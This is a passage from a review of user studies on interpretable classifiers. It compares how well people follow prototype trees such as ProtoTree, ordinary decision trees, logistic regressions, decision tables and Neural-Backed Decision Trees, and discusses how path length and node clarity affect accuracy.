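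A ProtoTree user has to match a prototype to a region at every right turn. These scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, so people can sometimes find the region that a model matched to a prototype. Seeing several patches probably helped, because they show what a prototype has in common across photographs, whereas a ProtoTree node shows only one patch. Nauta and colleagues had suggested showing a cluster of patches at each node, but nobody seems to have tried this with the tree. It would not help with left turns, where there is no region to find.

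*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduced ProtoViT, a flat prototype model, and compared it with ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet. Ten college students rated how well they understood each model's reasoning on ten bird photographs, and they gave ProtoViT the highest average. The sample is very small, and such ratings can be unreliable. HIVE's participants rated their understanding as better than fair, but their answers were no better than guesses.

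*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) reports the most relevant recent study of hierarchies, though its models use named concepts instead of prototypes. Participants answered up to 100 questions, which asked either whether a sub-concept was an example of its parent concept or whether a photograph showed a given concept. These questions test whether the concepts in the hierarchy are sensibly named and placed. They could not be asked about a ProtoTree, because its nodes have no names, but they could be asked about HPnet and HComP-Net, at least for their broad classes. Participants did not have to follow a photograph through the levels to a prediction, so the study does not show whether the levels help people to follow the model.

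## Tests of decision trees against other model forms

HIVE's participants did well on a small decision tree about fruit, where every question had a clear answer. Several research teams have tested ordinary decision trees of this kind, in which a node might split on whether a person is over 50. Their experiments show how well people handle a sequence of clear decisions, and some also compare decision trees with weighted sums, tables or lists of rules.

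### A tree, a weighted sum and a small neural network

The most direct support for the idea that trees are easier than sums comes from *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019). The study recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, in random order. The data were artificial, with two to five numbers per input, so subject knowledge couldn't help.

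For each model, participants first worked out its yes-or-no answer for one input. Then one of the numbers changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer without space to redo the calculation. These tasks measure how well participants can predict a model's output and answer a what-if question about it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Ability | Guessing | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
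|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | 50% | 77.1% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Answering a what-if question | 50% | 77.3% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| Both | 25% | 63.9% | 45.7% | 36.2% |

The tree's lead over logistic regression is 13 to 18 points, far too large to be chance with this many people. But 77% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is what we would expect if 54% of people knew the answer and the rest guessed. Many people made mistakes even though they only had to judge whether one number was larger than another.

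Much of the trees' lead over logistic regression probably comes from arithmetic. Participants read the tree as a flow chart, but for logistic regression they filled in a form, multiplying each input by a decimal weight, adding the results and typing a formula into a search engine. A prototype network's score sheet prints each similarity, weight and total, so readers don't have to calculate them. When Davoodi and colleagues showed ProtoPNet's results this way, participants named the model's chosen class 96% of the time. The comparison with logistic regression therefore shows that trees are easier to use than sums people must calculate themselves, which flat prototype scoring doesn't require.

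### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tried to predict how hard a model is to work through by counting the operations a computer performs to classify one input. In their tree, each decision takes three operations (looking up a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and choosing a branch), and the final leaf adds two. An input that passes five decisions needs 17 operations, and one that passes ten needs 32.

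As the number of operations rose, people took longer with all three kinds of model, and some needed more than half an hour for the neural network. Accuracy fell clearly only for trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the logistic regressions and networks covered too narrow a range of operation counts to show a trend, or that some people never understood those tasks. They also suspect that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the neural networks were that large, so this apparent limit could reflect the type of model rather than its size.

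By this count, the average path in the bird ProtoTree, with 8.3 decisions, needs about 27 operations, well within the range that people managed. But this figure is misleading because it treats a prototype comparison as a check of one number against another. To find the distance from a prototype to a single patch, ProtoTree subtracts 256 pairs of numbers, squares and adds the differences, and takes a square root, for a total of 768 operations. It does this for 49 patches, or about 37,600 operations per node, not counting the network that produced the patches. The reader instead compares two pictures by eye, and the operation count can't predict how often the reader's judgment matches the model's.

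### What makes a tree harder to use

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only decision trees and varied their shape. The trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, using facts like whether the animal has feathers or lays eggs. They had 3 to 11 leaves, and answering a question could mean following up to seven decisions. The 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, computing staff and students, and 52 of them finished every task.

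| Task | Average time (seconds) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 | 97.6% |
| Say which facts would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 25.9 | 72.8% |

The classification task measures whether people can predict the output, and the second task is a demanding form of what-if question. These respondents did much better than the people on Prolific. They had more training, familiar subject matter and a practice question they had to get right before each task. Within the group, data-mining experts did better than students, with 96% correct against 83% in the second task and 89% against 64% in the last.

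The depth of the leaf people needed to reach slowed them down most. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed by one step in this depth while the number of leaves and branches per node stayed the same. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. Correctness did not change. In the other tasks, correctness fell as depth increased, but not significantly with about 50 people.

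Six studies by Lage and colleagues, summarised by Slack and colleagues, found the same pattern with *decision sets* (collections of if-then rules). Across 900 participants, more complex logic slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. Longer paths therefore first increase the time and effort needed, and also reduce accuracy when there are many decisions or the readers are inexperienced, as on Prolific.

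The difficulty of understanding one prediction depended mostly on the depth of its leaf, and the depth of the whole tree mattered much less. Respondents compared two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally easy to understand. The average was 0.15. How hard people found a tree as a whole was closely correlated with its number of leaves (0.97 across 11 trees).

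ProtoTree's average path is only slightly longer than the longest in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, but it has about 200 leaves, compared with 11 for the largest tree in the survey. The researchers warn against applying their results to large trees. However, more leaves made trees harder to understand across the sizes they tested, and HIVE's pilot participants found the full ProtoTree overwhelming.

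Piltaver and colleagues also advise putting the most common cases near the root, so that most inputs have short paths. This works when a few classes dominate, but it would help little with the 200 bird species, which are almost equally common.

### Tables and rules

Trees have not always outperformed other readable formats. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared them with decision tables and lists of rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, with an outcome for each. In a *single-hit* table, every case matches exactly one combination. Participants classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured their accuracy, time and confidence.

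According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured the single-hit tables. This is limited evidence, because the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models had only two classes. It is still relevant here because a table shows the conditions side by side instead of one after another. However, tables can become too large when there are many conditions. Eight yes-or-no conditions can need 256 combinations, and ProtoTree has about 200 prototypes.

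Trees have done better when people are asked for their opinions. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), whose study Piltaver and colleagues also describe, asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, and the students found trees easier to understand than rules. The study measured preference, not how well the students could use the models.

### Neural-Backed Decision Trees

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layer of a neural network image classifier with a tree of its classes. An ordinary last layer holds a list of weights for each class and uses it to score that class. Wan and colleagues grouped the classes with the most similar weights, then grouped the groups until a single root remained. They named the nodes with WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, so a node above "cat" and "dog" might be "mammal".

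A node's score is the average score of the classes below it. Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 6 for cat, 0 for dog, 4 for plane and 3.5 for ship. A flat classifier picks the cat. In the tree, "animal" averages 3 and "vehicle" averages 3.75, so a softmax gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.68. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the plane 0.42 and the cat 0.32, so the tree picks the plane.

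The tree's predictions can therefore differ from those of a flat list, although both start from the same scores. To make both agree with the labels, Wan and colleagues add a training term for the tree's predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the tree scored 61.93% without this term and 77.09% with it, compared with 75.92% for the original network.

Like ProtoTree, the tree picks the leaf with the highest path probability. Greedily following the more probable branch at each node instead lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, but by 2.2 to 3.3 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. ProtoTree lost about 0.1 points on a similar number of classes. The greedy path is therefore less reliable for finding this model's label than ProtoTree's, although the difference hardly matters for the surveys below, which used CIFAR-10.

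#### Spotting a wrong prediction

One survey asked people which of three images the model had misclassified. They saw an explanation but not the final prediction. The tree's explanation was a series such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)". The alternative was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the prediction, together with class probabilities. People answered correctly in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with the saliency maps.

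Wan and colleagues say that people recognised mistakes nearly three times better with the tree than with saliency maps. If each person had to pick one of the three images, guessing would have produced about 200 correct answers. The tree's group did slightly better than that and the saliency group did far worse, so most of the threefold gap comes from how badly the saliency maps misled people.

The tree scored poorly partly because the survey hid the last decision, where about 37% of its errors happen. If the other 63% were visible in principle and everyone who missed them guessed, people recognised roughly one visible error in seven. When HIVE tested the same ability with ProtoTree, people performed at chance. Readable words at the nodes seem to have helped only a little.

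#### Following and preferring the tree

Another survey used CIFAR-10 photographs so blurred that people classified 27.2% correctly on their own. Participants then saw two conflicting suggestions, one from the tree with its path and one from the original network with a saliency map. Each model was right in 30% of cases, and both were wrong in the other 40%. Participants agreed with the tree in 52% of their 600 responses and with the network in 28%.

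Wan and colleagues read this as improved trust, but the tree deserved no more trust than the network, because both were right equally often. People's accuracy did rise to 42.5%, or 255 correct answers in all. Choosing blindly between the two suggestions would have given only about 144 correct answers out of the 479 times they followed one, so they must have had some sense of which was right. The published totals don't show whether that sense came from the tree's path, the saliency map or the blurred photograph.

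In the last survey, 374 people chose between the two explanations when the models agreed. Of these, 65.9% preferred the tree, and 73.5% did when the prediction was wrong. This could be a concern because Wan and colleagues define an interpretable model as one whose mistakes people can detect, and an explanation that people trust more when it is wrong does not fit that definition well.

None of the three surveys compared the tree with a list of similarity scores. A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network used but not why the network's output favored one class over another, so a flat list of named evidence might also have outperformed the saliency map.

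### From clear questions to resemblances

The finding about path length should carry over to prototype trees. Comparing two pictures takes at least as long as checking whether an animal has feathers, so each extra node adds time and effort. Path length is likely to affect accuracy much more than in ordinary trees, because the decisions are less reliable.

If every classification question in Piltaver and colleagues' survey had needed only one decision, people would have made each decision correctly 97.6% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, they would get eight in a row right 82% of the time. Most of the questions needed more than one decision, so the true accuracy per decision is higher. HIVE's results for ProtoTree imply that people are right about 58% of the time at each node and 1.3% of the time over eight nodes.

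Shortening the path to four decisions would raise the first figure to 91% and the second to 11%. Clearer nodes would therefore help people reach the right leaf far more than a shallower tree would. PivotTree's paths of at most four decisions would still help if people could judge its pivots well.

Meaningful names help make ordinary nodes clear. Piltaver and colleagues showed people two versions of the same tree, one with meaningful attribute and class names and one with random names. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average preference for the meaningful names was 1.54, not far below the 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10. Taxonomy trees should get part of this benefit because their broad classes have names, but ProtoTree should not.

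A node's name can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues based each name on the classes below the node, but the network may have grouped those classes by something else. When they gave a CIFAR-10 tree photographs of seashores, it sent 88% of them to a group of vehicles that appear against blue backgrounds. They propose testing a name by sending images from unfamiliar classes through the node. A node that separates animals from vehicles sorted 74.79% of images from 71 unseen classes correctly. The same test would be hard to run on a prototype, because someone would first have to put into words what the picture stands for.

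Piltaver and colleagues also found that people were slower, made more errors and reported more difficulty when checking a negated statement than a positive one. This effect was larger than that of depth, leaves or branches. The negation was in the statement, not in the tree, so the result applies only indirectly to ProtoTree's left turns, which mean that a prototype is absent. Those are probably harder still, because the reader has only a picture of what is missing.

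A ProtoTree answers what-if questions less fully than a decision tree on tabular data. In both, a reader can follow the other branch at a node to see where it leads, but in a ProtoTree they can't tell which change to the bird would send it down that branch. A test such as "age above 50" specifies the change needed, whereas a paler chest or a different pose may or may not move the nearest image patch far enough from the prototype.

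The advantage of trees over weighted sums is the finding least likely to carry over to prototype trees, because it came largely from sparing readers arithmetic, which a printed score sheet also does. A prototype tree requires fewer comparisons than flat scoring, but each misjudged comparison matters more. Which effect is larger depends on how often people misjudge a prototype, and experiments on ordinary trees cannot measure that.
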